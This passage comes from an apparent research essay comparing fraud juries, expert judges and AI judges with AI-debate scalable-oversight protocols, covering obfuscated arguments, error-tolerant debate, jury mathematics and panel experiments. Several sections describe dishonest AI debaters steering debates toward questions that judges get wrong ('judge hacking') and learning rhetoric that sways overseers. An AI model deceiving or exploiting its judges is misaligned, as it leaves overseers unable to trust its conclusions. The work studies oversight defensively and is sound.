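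If an honest prover can find only unstable arguments, the estimator can defeat them. False arguments still lose on average, but people can't use debate to confirm some true answers. Barnes raised this problem when *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) announced the protocol. She admired the mathematics but didn't think it should much change anyone's view of the problem. In her view, people could already stay safe by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. The hard part was accepting the honest ones, and she didn't think the protocol did this for her original examples.

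#### Objecting that an argument is too fragile

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler protocol. The second debater can win by showing that the first has divided a claim in a way that is too sensitive to small errors. Otherwise, the second debater picks a part at random, using probabilities calculated from the structure of the argument, and the debate continues on that part. Unlike prover-estimator debate, this protocol has a guarantee for each individual question.

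If every division has a *ρ* of 4 and there are three rounds, one debate has at least a 1 in 64 chance of reaching a claim that a person can recognise as false. About 190 debates would give a 95% chance of catching the lie at least once. By comparison, dividing a claim into 99 parts three times would produce nearly a million final claims to check. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do fundamentally better for such problems if it uses only human judges' answers to questions and no information about how they reach those answers.

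If a few wrong judgements wouldn't change the conclusion, a second debater may not be necessary. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) shows that a checker can in that case verify a single AI's work by testing a small sample of the judgements it relied on. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) makes this more efficient by returning the AI to an earlier saved state before each question, much as Barnes and colleagues did with their copies. In a test where an image classifier stood in for the human judge, the checker typically consulted the classifier 76 times, even for a computation that used it 67 million times. The method fails if the AI can keep notes somewhere that the checker doesn't reset.

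These results are a reason to build the argument in a fraud case from many independent pieces of evidence, even if a single chain of reasoning would be shorter. They are also a reason for the debate judge to ask how many of those pieces would have to be wrong to change the conclusion.

### When the judge is sometimes wrong

Prover-estimator debate treats the human judge's ruling in the last round as the truth. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) more realistically assumes that people are wrong about some small fraction *ε* of questions and that nobody knows which.

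Irving proposes letting the debater attacking a claim overrule the human judge's answers, but only on a fraction *ε* of questions. Suppose the claim is that the company was right to book the sales. If the whole defence depends on one answer about what "control" of the pumps means, the attacker can overrule that answer and win. The attacker may not be able to overrule enough answers to win if the defence has several other good arguments independent of that one. With ideal debaters, a claim survives exactly when some argument for it can withstand errors in a fraction *ε* of the judge's answers.

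To prevent the attacker from overruling whichever answer is inconvenient at the time, the system saves a copy of the attacker at the start and later asks the copy whether it would overrule the answer to a given question. The people running the debate can check that the copy doesn't overrule too many answers by asking it about a random sample of questions.

The choice of sample questions matters because a judge who is wrong about 1% of everyday questions could be wrong about most of the strange ones that debaters have learned to end on. Irving points out that researchers can at least identify those questions by watching trained debaters.

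Wei Dai, commenting on the proposal, asked how anyone could choose *ε* by experiment when many of the questions have no known answer to compare with the judge's. Irving replied that a team of experts with more time could sometimes supply better answers. Otherwise, designers could raise *ε* until the system stopped making useful progress and then lower it a little. Irving admitted that the second option "isn't amazing", since it sets *ε* by what is practical rather than what is safe.

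Dai also doubted that many arguments would survive. Questions about sellers who store goods for their customers make up far less than 1% of everything people might ask a judge, so an attacker allowed to overrule 1% of all answers could overrule every one that mattered in the pump debate. Irving's reply did not address this. One possible response is to set the limit as a share of only the questions that come up in debates about that kind of sale. The error rate would then have to be measured on the same questions, which accountants could do by checking a sample of the rulings lay judges gave at the end of such debates.

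## Do several lay judges decide better than one?

If every lay judge is wrong about some questions and nobody knows which, adding more judges can help, but only if they don't all make the same mistakes. English criminal courts use twelve jurors, while nearly all experiments on AI debate have used one judge per debate.

### When a majority beats its members

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet worked out how often a majority vote is right. Suppose 11 judges choose between two answers, each is right 60% of the time, and one judge's mistakes have no connection with another's. The majority is right if at least six of them are, which has a probability of

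Σ C(11, *k*) × 0.6ᵏ × 0.4¹¹⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.75

where the sum runs from *k* = 6 to *k* = 11, and C(11, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* judges are right. So 11 mediocre judges are right about 75% of the time. But if each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 25% of the time, and a single judge would do better.

| Judges voting | Majority right if each judge is right 40% of the time | If 60% | If 80% |
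|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 60% | 80% |
| 3 | 35% | 65% | 90% |
| 7 | 29% | 71% | 97% |
| 11 | 25% | 75% | 99% |

These figures assume that judges err independently, but members of a jury all hear the same evidence. In *Should Juries Deliberate?*, Hedden describes how Dietrich and List adapted the theorem to this situation in 2004. In their version, as a jury grows, its majority becomes more likely to draw the conclusion that the evidence supports, so a larger jury is more likely to be wrong if the evidence is misleading. In the pump debate, if the second debater never finds the January entries in the warehouse log, a hundred judges reading the transcript will miss them too.

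AI judges can share most of their errors. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *SLMJury*, had 16 small AI models check whether solutions to maths, science and general reasoning problems matched a reference answer. The task involved no debate. The best model was right 89.55% of the time. *SLMJury* then tested every panel of three from the top five models, but majority voting added only 0.06 percentage points. Three judges who were each right 89% of the time and made independent errors would have reached about 97%. The models must mostly have failed on the same items, though some of those failures could be faults in the automatic marking.

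### What jurors gain and lose by talking

Jurors talk before they vote, which lets those who followed the evidence help those who didn't. Hans and several collaborators tested mock jurors' understanding of DNA evidence before and after they deliberated. Jurors with less formal education understood less at first and gained the most. In the filmed deliberations of Arizona civil juries, the jurors who seemed to have mastered the evidence helped the others and tended to have the most influence. The Jubilee Line jurors described something similar.

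But the people who understand most don't always have the most influence. According to research that Hedden reviews, men speak more than women on juries, and jurors of higher social status speak more than those of lower status. When jurors elect a foreman, they disproportionately choose men, people of higher social class and people sitting at the end of the table.

Pritchard and Keenan found in 2002 that deliberation improved mock jurors' memory of a trial only slightly, and made them more confident whether or not they were right.

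Even sensible people can mislead one another. In an experiment by Anderson and Holt, an urn held either two red balls and one white or two white and one red. Each person in turn privately saw one ball, put it back, and told the group whether they thought the urn was mostly red or mostly white. If the first two people say "mostly red", a third who draws a white ball should still say "mostly red", because two red draws outweigh one white. Everyone afterwards should reason the same way, so the later guesses add no information. When the urn is mostly white, the first two people will both draw red one time in nine, and the whole group will then be wrong. Jurors have less private information, but they remember different parts of a trial, and the first few to speak could sway the rest in a similar way.

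A unanimous verdict can therefore hide a good deal of doubt. Waters and Hans surveyed about 3,500 jurors in four large American city courts where verdicts had to be unanimous. In 38% of juries, at least one juror would have decided the case the other way if deciding alone. Some of these jurors may have given in to pressure, and others may have agreed so that they could go home.

Hedden concludes that juries should not deliberate freely, and should perhaps vote in secret or average their estimates of the probability of guilt. The evidence for this is incomplete, as Hedden partly concedes. Many jury studies compare one kind of deliberating jury with another, not with one that doesn't deliberate. Poama (2020), in *Waiving jury deliberation*, considers the reliability of deliberation uncertain enough to call for humility. One direct comparison, *Judicial error by groups and individuals*, reports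 that having more than one person consider a criminal case effectively reduced errors, but that they didn't need to deliberate about every case.

Arizona also lets civil jurors discuss the evidence before the trial ends, and Hans recommends this. In a three-month fraud trial, an early talk could correct a juror's idea of what "control" of the pumps means before the juror misreads weeks of testimony. But it could equally start a cascade before the defence has called a witness. Debate judges can avoid this dilemma because a debate is short enough for each judge to read it all and record a private answer before hearing from anyone else.

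### A test with 507 people

Carro and colleagues have run the main experiment on groups of people judging AI debates. They wrote 100 questions on ten scientific and technological subjects that most people know little about, such as planets outside the solar system and the 3D printing of human organs. One question was whether the United States restricted supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or stopped researching them because it considered them unworkable. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposing answers, each in three turns of at most 100 words.

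Participants first stated a general belief about the subject, such as whether anyone had ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. They then answered the specific question, read one debate and answered again. The researchers balanced the groups so that roughly half the participants started with the wrong general belief.

In the basic version, 92 people judged alone. After the debate, 19 of them had switched from the wrong answer to the right one and four from right to wrong, so accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). Consultancy did not improve accuracy, which went from 51.3% to 48.8%. Of the 80 people who questioned a single adviser, 16 switched to the right answer and 18 switched away from it. Yet their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100, a bigger increase than after debate.

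The final accuracy is less impressive than the improvement. With 92 people, 57.6% is not clearly better than guessing, and the final nine-point gap between debate and consultancy could be due to chance. The group started below 50% because so many members held the wrong general belief, so answering at random would also have raised its accuracy. But if the debate had just confused people into answering at random, many more of those who started out right should have switched to the wrong answer.

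The improvement came mostly from people who began with the wrong general belief. Their accuracy rose from 20% to 44%, while the others' rose from 62% to 70%, though neither change was statistically significant by itself. But in the COVID-19 experiment, debate was better at preserving right answers than at correcting wrong ones, perhaps because people hold firmer opinions about masks than about exoplanets.

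#### What voting added

The researchers simulated voting panels by sorting people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three and working out how each group would have voted. The majority was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. Weighting votes by confidence raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%.

Most of that improvement of nearly 20 points came from the debate, since the comparison is between the same groups before and after they read it. Comparing the groups with individuals who had also read a debate better shows what voting contributed. Those individuals were right 61.3% of the time in the pooled experiments, so a simple majority added about one point and confidence weighting about four. Condorcet's formula predicts 67% for a majority of three independent judges with that accuracy. The results from 72 groups are consistent with that prediction, but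 also with voting adding nothing. Confidence weighting gave the right answer in 47 groups and a simple majority in 45, a difference far too small to show which rule is better.

After the debate, the majority of a group was right 83% of the time if most members had started with the right general belief, but 42% of the time if most had started with the wrong one. A panel whose members share a misconception can therefore do worse than chance, even after hearing both sides.

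#### What discussion added

Another 127 people judged the debate alone and then discussed it in a text chat. Each chat had two to four participants, plus a coordinator who encouraged everyone to contribute and closed the discussion after three to ten minutes. Six people switched to the right answer and seven switched away from it, so accuracy barely changed, from 63.0% to 62.2%, while confidence rose from 66 to 71.

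In a hybrid version, 105 people each talked with two AI models, one arguing for each answer. Accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, but the increase was not statistically significant. This setup was closer to a second debate than to a jury, because the models had been told what to argue.

A ten-minute chat between strangers about a few hundred words of text is a weak test of jury deliberation, because jurors may talk for days and can go back to the exhibits. These participants also had less information to pool, since they had all just read the same short transcript. But a panel judging an AI debate would probably get about that much text and discussion time.

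### Panels of AI judges

Carro and colleagues also collected more than 75,000 judgements from AI models. The models could already answer many of the questions correctly, so there was less room for debate to improve their judgements. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Gemma 3 4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

To study how panels change their minds, the researchers instructed some models to hold the right general belief and others the wrong one. Each panel of three had two judges on one side and one on the other, and the wrong side had the majority in half the panels. If no judge changed its answer, voting would be right about half the time. After the debate, voting was right 53.8% of the time, or 55.3% with confidence weighting, and neither was a significant improvement on the votes before the debate.

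Requiring the judges to agree lowered their accuracy. It fell from 49.0% to 44.0% during the discussion, and from 92.6% to 81.9% in panels where most judges had been told the right general belief.

The judges tended to conform to the majority. When they could finish with different answers, 25.1% of those in the minority changed sides during the discussion, compared with 8.2% of those in the majority. When they had to agree, 53.8% of the minority and 5.1% of the majority changed sides.

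Minority judges were less likely to abandon the right answer, and more likely to adopt it, when the panel mixed different models. In panels of seven copies of the same model, minority judges with the right general belief abandoned the right answer 16.5% of the time, while those with the wrong belief adopted it 8.6% of the time. In panels that mixed five models, these rates were 11.1% and 27.8%. Discussion raised the accuracy of mixed panels of seven from 58.3% to 64.3%, while the accuracy of single-model panels fell slightly, from 50.9% to 48.1%. Panels of seven were not significantly more accurate than panels of three.

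Carro and colleagues suggest that wrong positions may be more persuasive than right ones among identical judges, which would be worrying for debate. But a model told to hold a false belief may have kept it because it was following instructions. The members of the mixed panels were different models and also had different invented personal backgrounds, so the experiment can't show which difference helped. The researchers didn't test voting in mixed panels.

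Discussion can lower accuracy even when the judges are different models. Laddha and colleagues had panels of three small models criticise one another's verdicts for up to five rounds. Accuracy fell in every arrangement they tried, including one that used different models.

### Could a panel prevent judge hacking?

When AI systems train against a judge, the judge's systematic errors are a greater danger than random ones. In *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026), which Carro and colleagues discuss, Voudouris, Witte and Akata argue that dishonest debaters could win by steering a recursive debate towards questions the judge systematically gets wrong. The three researchers propose juries to reduce this risk and call urgently for other solutions. Voudouris describes juries as only a partial remedy.

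An example shows why the mix of judges matters. Suppose a judge is right 80% of the time on most questions but only 20% of the time on questions about stored goods, because the judge assumes that whoever has the pumps on their premises controls them. Suppose also that a dishonest debater steers every debate to those questions.

- One such judge is right 20% of the time.
- Three judges with the same blind spot are right about 10% of the time by majority vote.
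- Three judges of whom only one has the blind spot are right about 70% of the time.

Adding similar judges makes the attack more reliable. Adding a judge who has worked in a warehouse and knows that a company can store goods it no longer controls might defeat the attack. The debater could then look for a question that confuses all three judges, so a varied panel makes judge hacking harder but not impossible. Choosing the judges at random after the debate would stop debaters from tailoring arguments to particular people, but debaters could still exploit errors that nearly everyone makes.

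If debaters can fool a whole panel at once, a unanimous vote can be a warning sign. Suppose 11 independent judges are each right 60% of the time. They will rarely all agree, but when they do, they will be right about 99% of the time. Now suppose that in one debate in a hundred, a debater finds a trick that fools everybody. Most unanimous votes will then come from the trick, so only about 26% of unanimous votes will be right, compared with about 88% of eight-to-three votes. *When Consensus Acquits* analyses the same reasoning for the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish court, where a unanimous vote to convict led to acquittal. The effect is much weaker if judges are accurate enough to agree often without being tricked. If each judge is right 90% of the time, about 97% of unanimous votes will still be right.

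The experiment by Carro and colleagues offers only indirect evidence on this problem. Its debaters argued for fixed statements and were not trained to exploit these judges, so it measured how panels do on average. Voudouris, Witte and Akata consider the worst case crucial, meaning the most damaging question a dishonest debater can reach. To test that case, researchers would have to train debaters against a panel and check whether the panel's accuracy falls.

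### Choosing the panel and its voting rule

English courts require jurors to discuss the case and nearly all agree. A trial judge may accept a majority verdict only after the jury has deliberated for at least two hours, and may wait more than a day in a long or complex case. With 11 or 12 jurors, at least ten must then agree. This makes some sense, because Hedden cites mock-jury research in which juries that had to be unanimous deliberated longer, took more votes and examined the evidence more thoroughly than those that needed only a large majority. A court also has to persuade the public to accept a single verdict that may send someone to prison.

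An AI debate has less need for its judges to agree. A split panel gives the people running the debate useful information, such as which questions to send to an expert. Training can also use the panel's average probability as the reward, so that a debater who convinces two of three judges gets a smaller reward than one who convinces all three. Forcing the judges to agree would discard this information, and results from the AI panels suggest it could also make the answers worse.

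If judges err independently and each is right 60% of the time, going from one judge to three adds about five percentage points to accuracy. Going from three to seven adds about six more but costs more than twice as much. In training, the money for a panel of seven could instead pay for one person to judge each of seven debates. Over thousands of debates, random errors tend to average out anyway, but systematic errors remain, even with a larger panel of similar people. A varied panel of three seems a reasonable place to start, with larger panels for single decisions that matter a great deal.

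Choosing judges of different ages or occupations helps only if they make different mistakes, which researchers can measure. If two judges are each wrong 20% of the time and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on about 4% of questions. If they are both wrong on 15% of questions, the second judge adds very little. A designer could give all candidates the same practice debates, with known answers, and choose people who are accurate individually and seldom wrong together. The practice debates should include arguments that have fooled earlier judges. Voudouris, Witte and Akata raise the open question of whether a panel should include AI models as well as people, and the same measurement would help to answer it.

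Each judge should give an answer and a probability in private before any discussion, which keeps judges from simply following one another and preserves early dissent. Whether to weight votes by confidence depends on how well the judges' confidence tracks their accuracy. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, people who were at least 75% confident after the debate were right 74% of the time. In the Brown experiment with detective stories, the most confident judges were right less than half the time, so giving their votes more weight would have done harm. UK AISI suggests studying two forms of weighting, one that gives less weight to a person's less confident answers and one that gives less weight to people whose confidence has been a poor guide to their accuracy. Only the second would protect a panel from a judge who is always certain.

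Discussion could still be worth testing on harder material than short transcripts about science. In the pump case, panels could vote privately, talk for 20 minutes with the accounting standard and the log in front of them, and vote privately again. Half the panels would see one version of the log and half would see the other. If discussion helps panel members understand the standard, the second vote should be more accurate with both versions. If panel members are only conforming, the second vote will be closer to unanimous but no more accurate.

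## Would professional judges or AI judges do better than lay people?

Adding more lay judges doesn't help if they all misunderstand the accounting standard, but one judge who knows accounting might get it right. English reformers have proposed replacing fraud juries with professionals for forty years. AI debate researchers often replace the human judge with an AI model, usually because it is cheaper.

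### From Roskill to the Courts and Tribunals Bill

In 1986 Lord Roskill's committee, with one member, Walter Merricks, dissenting, proposed that a judge and two lay members with business expertise should try complex frauds. Parliament kept the jury and created preparatory hearings, where the trial judge can settle points of law and narrow the issues before the jury is sworn in. Auld returned to the idea in 2001, recommending that a judge sit with expert lay members, or alone if the defendant chose.

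Section 43 of the Criminal Justice Act 2003 would have let prosecutors ask for a judge-alone trial if a fraud case was long or complex enough to overburden jurors. It never came into force. The government tried again with a separate Bill, but the House of Lords blocked it in March 2007, according to JUSTICE's *Fraud (Trials without a Jury) Bill*. JUSTICE, a law reform charity, had opposed the Bill. Parliament repealed section 43 in 2012.

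The retired judge Sir Brian Leveson revived the proposal when the government asked him to review the criminal courts. His *Independent Review of the Criminal Courts* (2025) set out two models. In one, a judge would sit with two paid experts in commerce and finance, who would help decide the facts but could not question witnesses. In the other, which Leveson preferred, the judge would sit alone. He thought that finding, training and allocating the experts would take a lot of work and perhaps a new organisation. According to Firth's *Judge or jury?*, the recommendation covers frauds whose dishonesty is hidden or whose complexity is beyond the general public's understanding.

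The government's Courts and Tribunals Bill included judge-alone fraud trials, along with a much wider plan for judges to try less serious cases alone. The Bill passed its first Commons vote by 304 to 203, but the Law Gazette noted that 88 Labour MPs had no vote recorded. On 4 October 2026 the government dropped the wider plan. It kept judge-alone trials for "technical and lengthy fraud and financial offences", according to the Ministry of Justice's *Justice reforms to be rolled out faster* (2026). The Commons passed the Bill on 13 October and the Lords debated it at report stage on 1 December, according to UK Parliament's *Courts and Tribunals Bill* (2026). As of 2 December it was not yet law because it still needed a third reading in the Lords.

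### Three reasons for replacing the jury

#### Comprehension

Roskill worried mainly that jurors could not follow the evidence. Leveson shares this concern, though he acknowledges that the Jubilee Line jurors seemed to understand their case. He doubts that better aids for jurors would guarantee a solution. WilmerHale's *UK Independent Review of the Criminal Courts* (2025), a law firm's commentary that praises most of his review, objects that his fraud proposal rests on anecdotal evidence.

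One of Leveson's examples, the Blue Arrow trial, is weaker than it looks. He writes that the Court of Appeal quashed the convictions because the trial was too long and complex for a fair verdict. But the appeal judges thought the trial could have been manageable if someone had cut it down at the start. A professional judge would also struggle if nobody had settled what most of the evidence was for.

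The more difficult disagreement is about dishonesty. English courts first decide what the defendant actually knew or believed, and then whether ordinary decent people would call the conduct dishonest. The Crown Prosecution Service told Leveson that jurors, as the defendant's peers, have a clear view of what is dishonest. Leveson accepts that jurors can recognise dishonesty in general, but thinks they may fail to recognise it in a banking or trading practice they don't understand.

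Both could be right about the pump case. A juror who thinks that booking any sale before delivery is a lie might wrongly condemn a finance director who followed the accounting standard. An accountant would know that the standard sometimes allows this, but one who has watched many companies stretch the rules might excuse something that ordinary people would call dishonest.

American courts have also argued about whether juries can understand complex cases. The US Constitution guarantees a jury in many federal civil cases, but in 1980 one federal appeals court held that a case could be so complex that using a jury would deny the parties a fair hearing. Another had refused to recognise such an exception in 1979, and the Supreme Court has never settled the matter.

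#### The burden on jurors

Sarah Sackman, the British courts minister, told MPs in a committee debate that the main issue with using juries in fraud trials was the burden on jurors (TheyWorkForYou, *Clause 4*, 2026). The government does not claim that juries are incapable of following these trials. Almost 3,000 jurors sat in trials lasting more than six weeks between January 2024 and December 2025. Leveson notes that most of the Jubilee Line jurors still had problems at work five months after the trial. Long trials may also make juries less representative, since fewer people can spare the time.

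Opponents reply that the Bill doesn't define "lengthy" or "complex". New Zealand allows a judge-alone trial on these grounds only if the trial still seems likely to exceed 20 sitting days after the court has taken all reasonable steps to shorten it. Under the English Bill, a single charge on a list of financial offences can make a whole case eligible for a judge-alone trial, unless the case also includes certain homicide or sexual offences. The committee rejected an amendment that would have required every charge to be on the list.

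Very long fraud trials are also rare. Geoffrey Rivlin, a retired judge, collected six years of figures from Southwark Crown Court, London's main venue for fraud cases, where he had presided. Most fraud trials there lasted less than three months, and only two lasted more than six months. Jessica Brown-Fuller, a Liberal Democrat MP, asked whether the government had considered having fraud juries sit only in the mornings, so that jurors could keep up with their other responsibilities. Sackman did not know of any modelling of this.

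#### Time and money

Sackman also argued that judges would be quicker. She said trials in New South Wales became 29% shorter when judges heard complex cases alone. But defendants there can choose a judge-alone trial, so judges and juries may hear different kinds of cases. The Criminal Bar Association pointed out that the estimated saving for England, about 20%, came with "very high levels of uncertainty".

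Yasmin Qureshi, a Labour MP and former prosecutor, told the committee that swearing in a jury takes only 20 to 30 minutes. A judge can work on other cases while a jury deliberates, but a judge sitting alone has to write a reasoned judgment. Red Lion Chambers' *Judge-Alone Trials in Serious Fraud* (2025) introduces the objections of Rivlin, who argues that a waiting jury makes lawyers get on with the case.

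Sackman expected the fraud clause to save about 500 sitting days. The Crown Court sits for more than 100,000 days a year, so even if the saving recurred every year, it would be less than 0.5% of the court's time. Belton (2026), in *Will removing juries speed up fraud trials?*, thinks the effect on delay matters more than whether judges understand financial evidence better.

Some opponents would keep juries even if judges were faster and equally accurate. JUSTICE (2007) called the jury a safeguard against injustice and a source of public confidence in the courts.

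For AI debate, comprehension is the most important of these reasons. Reading a debate takes minutes, so people wouldn't risk their jobs by judging one, but paying them to judge thousands could be expensive.

### How often judges and juries agree

If juries often misunderstood the evidence, we might expect trial judges to disagree with them often, especially in difficult cases. In *The American Jury* (1966), Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel asked American judges how they would have decided 3,576 criminal cases that juries had tried. For cases in which the jury could not agree, the table counts half as acquittals and half as convictions.

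| | Jury acquitted | Jury convicted |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge would have acquitted** | 14% | 3% |
| **Judge would have convicted** | 19% | 64% |

Judges and juries agreed in 78% of cases. Some of this agreement would have occurred anyway, because both usually favoured conviction. Judges would have convicted in 83% of cases and juries did so in 67%, so even unrelated verdicts would have matched about

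0.83 × 0.67 + 0.17 × 0.33 ≈ 0.61

or 61% of the time. Disagreement was no more common in cases that the judges considered hard to understand. This is evidence against the theory that juries depart from judges because the evidence confuses them.

Theodore Eisenberg and colleagues repeated part of the study in 2005, using more than 300 trials from four American courts, and found that judges and juries agreed at almost the same rate as before. When the evidence was of medium strength, judges were more willing than juries to convict. They may therefore disagree partly because judges require less proof.

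Agreement can't show who is right. Suppose that judges and juries are equally accurate, each being right with probability *p*, and that their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

*p*² + (1 − *p*)² = 0.78

which gives *p* ≈ 0.87. But if judges were right 95% of the time, the same agreement would imply that juries were right 81% of the time, and the two figures could equally be the other way round. Judges and juries also hear the same misleading witnesses, so they probably share some errors. In that case both could be less accurate than these figures suggest.

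#### The Crown Court Study

The best English evidence comes from a survey of more than 800 jury trials in nearly every Crown Court in England and Wales over two weeks in February 1992. Zander returned to the results in 2026 because of the government's plans, in *What the Crown Court Study tells as to Whether Trial by Jury*.

The survey asked judges, lawyers and police officers what they thought of each verdict. Judges found 4% of convictions and 25% of acquittals surprising, or 14% of verdicts overall. Prosecution barristers gave similar answers, but police officers found 47% of acquittals surprising.

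People who were surprised by a verdict did not usually think the jury had been irrational. Judges considered 86% of verdicts understandable in light of the evidence, 12% against the weight of the evidence but explicable, and only 2% inexplicable. Even the police considered 78% understandable. Respondents attributed the doubtful verdicts to factors such as sympathy for the defendant, police misconduct or a case that seemed too trivial.

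Zander sees this as strong support for juries, and infers that judge-alone trials would produce fewer acquittals. The inference seems reasonable, but it is indirect because the survey did not ask judges what verdict they would have given, and a judge can find a verdict understandable and still think it wrong.

The study is much weaker evidence about complex fraud. Of the estimated 831 jury trials, only 38 lasted more than three weeks, and four lasted more than 11 weeks. Evidence seems to have been harder to remember in longer trials. In one-day trials, 5% of jurors said it was difficult to remember, compared with 27% in trials lasting more than a week. Jury foremen also reported about 114 jurors, in 41 cases, who lacked the ability to understand the details of their case.

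### Mistakes that trial judges make

Judges can make the same errors as jurors despite their legal training. In *Inside the Judicial Mind* (2001), Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich gave 167 American federal magistrate judges several short cases. In one, the judges had to decide how much to award a man badly injured by a truck. Some first had to rule on a weak argument that the claim was worth less than $75,000, the minimum for a federal court. These judges awarded an average of $882,000, while the others awarded an average of $1,249,000. The $75,000 figure seems to have lowered their awards, even though they had little reason to take it seriously.

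The same three researchers also found, in *Can Judges Ignore Inadmissible Information?* (2005), that judges often failed to ignore evidence they had ruled out, although they succeeded in some situations. In an earlier experiment by Landsman and Rakos, inadmissible evidence in a civil case influenced judges and jurors to a similar extent.

This matters more when there is no jury. Qureshi explained to the committee that a judge can send jurors out of the room while the lawyers argue about whether to admit a piece of evidence. If the judge excludes it, the jurors never learn of it. A judge sitting alone has to hear about the evidence to make the ruling and, if it is excluded, has to disregard it when deciding the verdict.

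Judges may not be much better than jurors at assessing technical evidence. Kovera and McAuliff (2000) asked 144 Florida judges whether they would admit an expert's study in a sexual harassment case. Some read about a sound study, and others read about one with a flaw such as a missing control group. The flaws made little difference to their decisions. Kovera and others have found the same insensitivity in jurors.

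These were American judges considering subjects other than accounting. Leveson says that many English criminal judges have vast experience of commercial and financial issues, and such a judge may well read a balance sheet better than a juror. That advantage would come from experience with fraud rather than legal training, so a court would need to choose judges who have that experience.

### AI models as debate judges

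AI debate judges have two uses. In an experiment, a weak model can stand in for a person because it can judge thousands of debates cheaply, and it matters whether the model makes the same mistakes as people. A model can also be the actual judge when a company trains its systems, and then it matters whether the model makes few enough mistakes.

The largest early test came from Google DeepMind. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) had copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro debate questions from nine datasets covering reading comprehension, mathematics, logic, science and images. Most of the judges were weaker models.

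Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy on every kind of task when the consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time. Compared with judges who answered without help, debate improved accuracy when the debaters could see a text that the judge couldn't, but results were mixed when the debaters had the same information as the judge and were only more capable. This fits the pattern in the human experiments, where debate made up for a lack of documents better than for a lack of skill.

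When the debaters and consultants could choose which answer to defend, the judge accepted wrong answers less often in debate than in consultancy. Stronger debaters also made judges somewhat more accurate. The researchers had not trained any of the models to debate or judge, and all the models are far behind today's, so the results are more useful for deciding which comparisons to run than for estimating how well AI judges perform now.

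In Khan and colleagues' story debates, debate raised the accuracy of AI judges from 48% to 76% and that of human judges from 60% to 88%. The gain was about the same for both, but an experimenter who used only AI judges would have underestimated how often people reached the right answer. Carro and colleagues found that debate made one strong AI judge more accurate and a small one much less accurate, so results from one model may not apply to another.

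The rhetorical tricks in the Brown experiment worked on AI models first and then on people. But nobody showed people the tricks that had failed on the models, so we can't learn from the experiment how well an AI judge predicts what will mislead a person. Researchers would need to show human judges some of the rejected debates to find out.

#### Agreement and consistency

Developers often evaluate AI judges by how often they agree with people, which raises the same problem as comparing judges with juries. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), Zheng, Chiang and colleagues asked GPT-4 and human experts to choose the better of two chatbot answers. Leaving out ties, GPT-4 agreed with the experts 85% of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 81%.

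GPT-4 looked as reliable as a person by this measure. But when the researchers swapped the order of the two answers, it gave the same verdict only 65% of the time. Newer models may do better, but a designer should still run this check on any AI judge.

Designers can easily check whether the order of the debaters affects an AI judge's verdict, because a model can judge the same debate twice without remembering the first time. In the pump debate, a designer could put the debater who defends the sale first in one copy of the transcript and second in another. If the AI judge reaches different verdicts, the designer should not trust either one. A person would remember the debate, so the designer would have to compare different people.

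An AI judge can also read the whole warehouse log without losing focus, which no juror could do in the third month of a trial. But this makes it a poor stand-in for a juror in experiments. If it can find the January entries by itself, the experiment won't show whether a debater could have brought them to a lay person's attention.

### What expertise buys and what it costs

An accountant judging the pump debate would already know that a company can lose control of goods it still stores. The accountant could also notice if both debaters had overlooked one of the standard's four conditions. A quotation tool or list of questions would let a lay judge do the same only if someone who understands the standard had prepared it.

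A professional judge who sits alone has to explain the verdict, and an appeal court can check the explanation. If the judge acquitted because he thought the replacement pumps made the sale proper, the written judgment would reveal the mistake, which a jury's bare "not guilty" would not. A debate protocol can get the same benefit without expert judges by requiring whoever judges to give reasons, as long as someone able to assess those reasons reads them.

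Experts may also bring in evidence that nobody gets to challenge. Suppose a judge sits with an accountant, as in Leveson's first model, and the accountant says in private that auditors usually accept replacement goods. The defence and prosecution experts can't reply, because they never hear it. A debate protocol could avoid this by having expert judges state any such belief before the final round, so both debaters could respond.

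The same risk exists with an AI judge, which may hold beliefs that its operators don't know about. If it comes from the same family of models as the debaters, it may also share their mistakes. If all three held the same false belief about the accounting standard, the debaters might not challenge it and the judge might not notice it.

Whether an expert is worth the money depends on what else it could buy. Suppose an accountant judges about 87% of debates like this one correctly, and a lay judge about 75%. If an accountant costs as much as seven lay judges, a majority vote of the seven would be right about 93% of the time, provided their errors were independent. But if most of the seven share a misconception about "control", the accountant will be the better choice.

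There may be no expert to hire for the hardest questions, so a protocol that works only with expert judges would fail on the questions where it is most needed. Experts can still help test protocols on questions they can answer. An experiment could give the pump case to accountants and lay people. Half of each group would read the debate, and the other half would read only the standard and the log. Researchers would need to use both versions of the log.

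If lay people who read the debate were nearly as accurate as accountants who didn't, the debate would be partly making up for the lay people's lack of expertise. If the debate made accountants less accurate, it would be misleading people despite their expertise, and the designer would have reason to worry about any judge, lay or professional, who relied on it.

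## Where does the comparison between courts and AI debate fail?

When a company trains AI systems by debate, the debaters argue before the same judge many thousands of times and learn from each verdict, whereas a fraud jury hears only one case. Courts and AI debate differ in other ways, some of which favour debate, but this difference most limits what a designer can learn from juries.

### Practising on the judge

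Hearings are easy to repeat with AI judges. The Law Society of Ireland's *Judge Dread?* describes an experiment in which researchers put advocates' arguments to AI judges 24,000 times to measure the judges' preferences, choosing at random which advocate appeared on each side. Training on that many verdicts would teach debaters to satisfy the judges' preferences, whether or not those preferences had anything to do with the truth.

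In the main debate experiments with human judges, nobody trained the debaters on those judges' verdicts. Khan and colleagues came closest, by having an AI model select the most persuasive arguments, but their judges' high accuracy is still weak evidence of how well people would judge debaters trained on their verdicts. The rhetorical techniques in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* swayed people even though they had been screened only on AI models.

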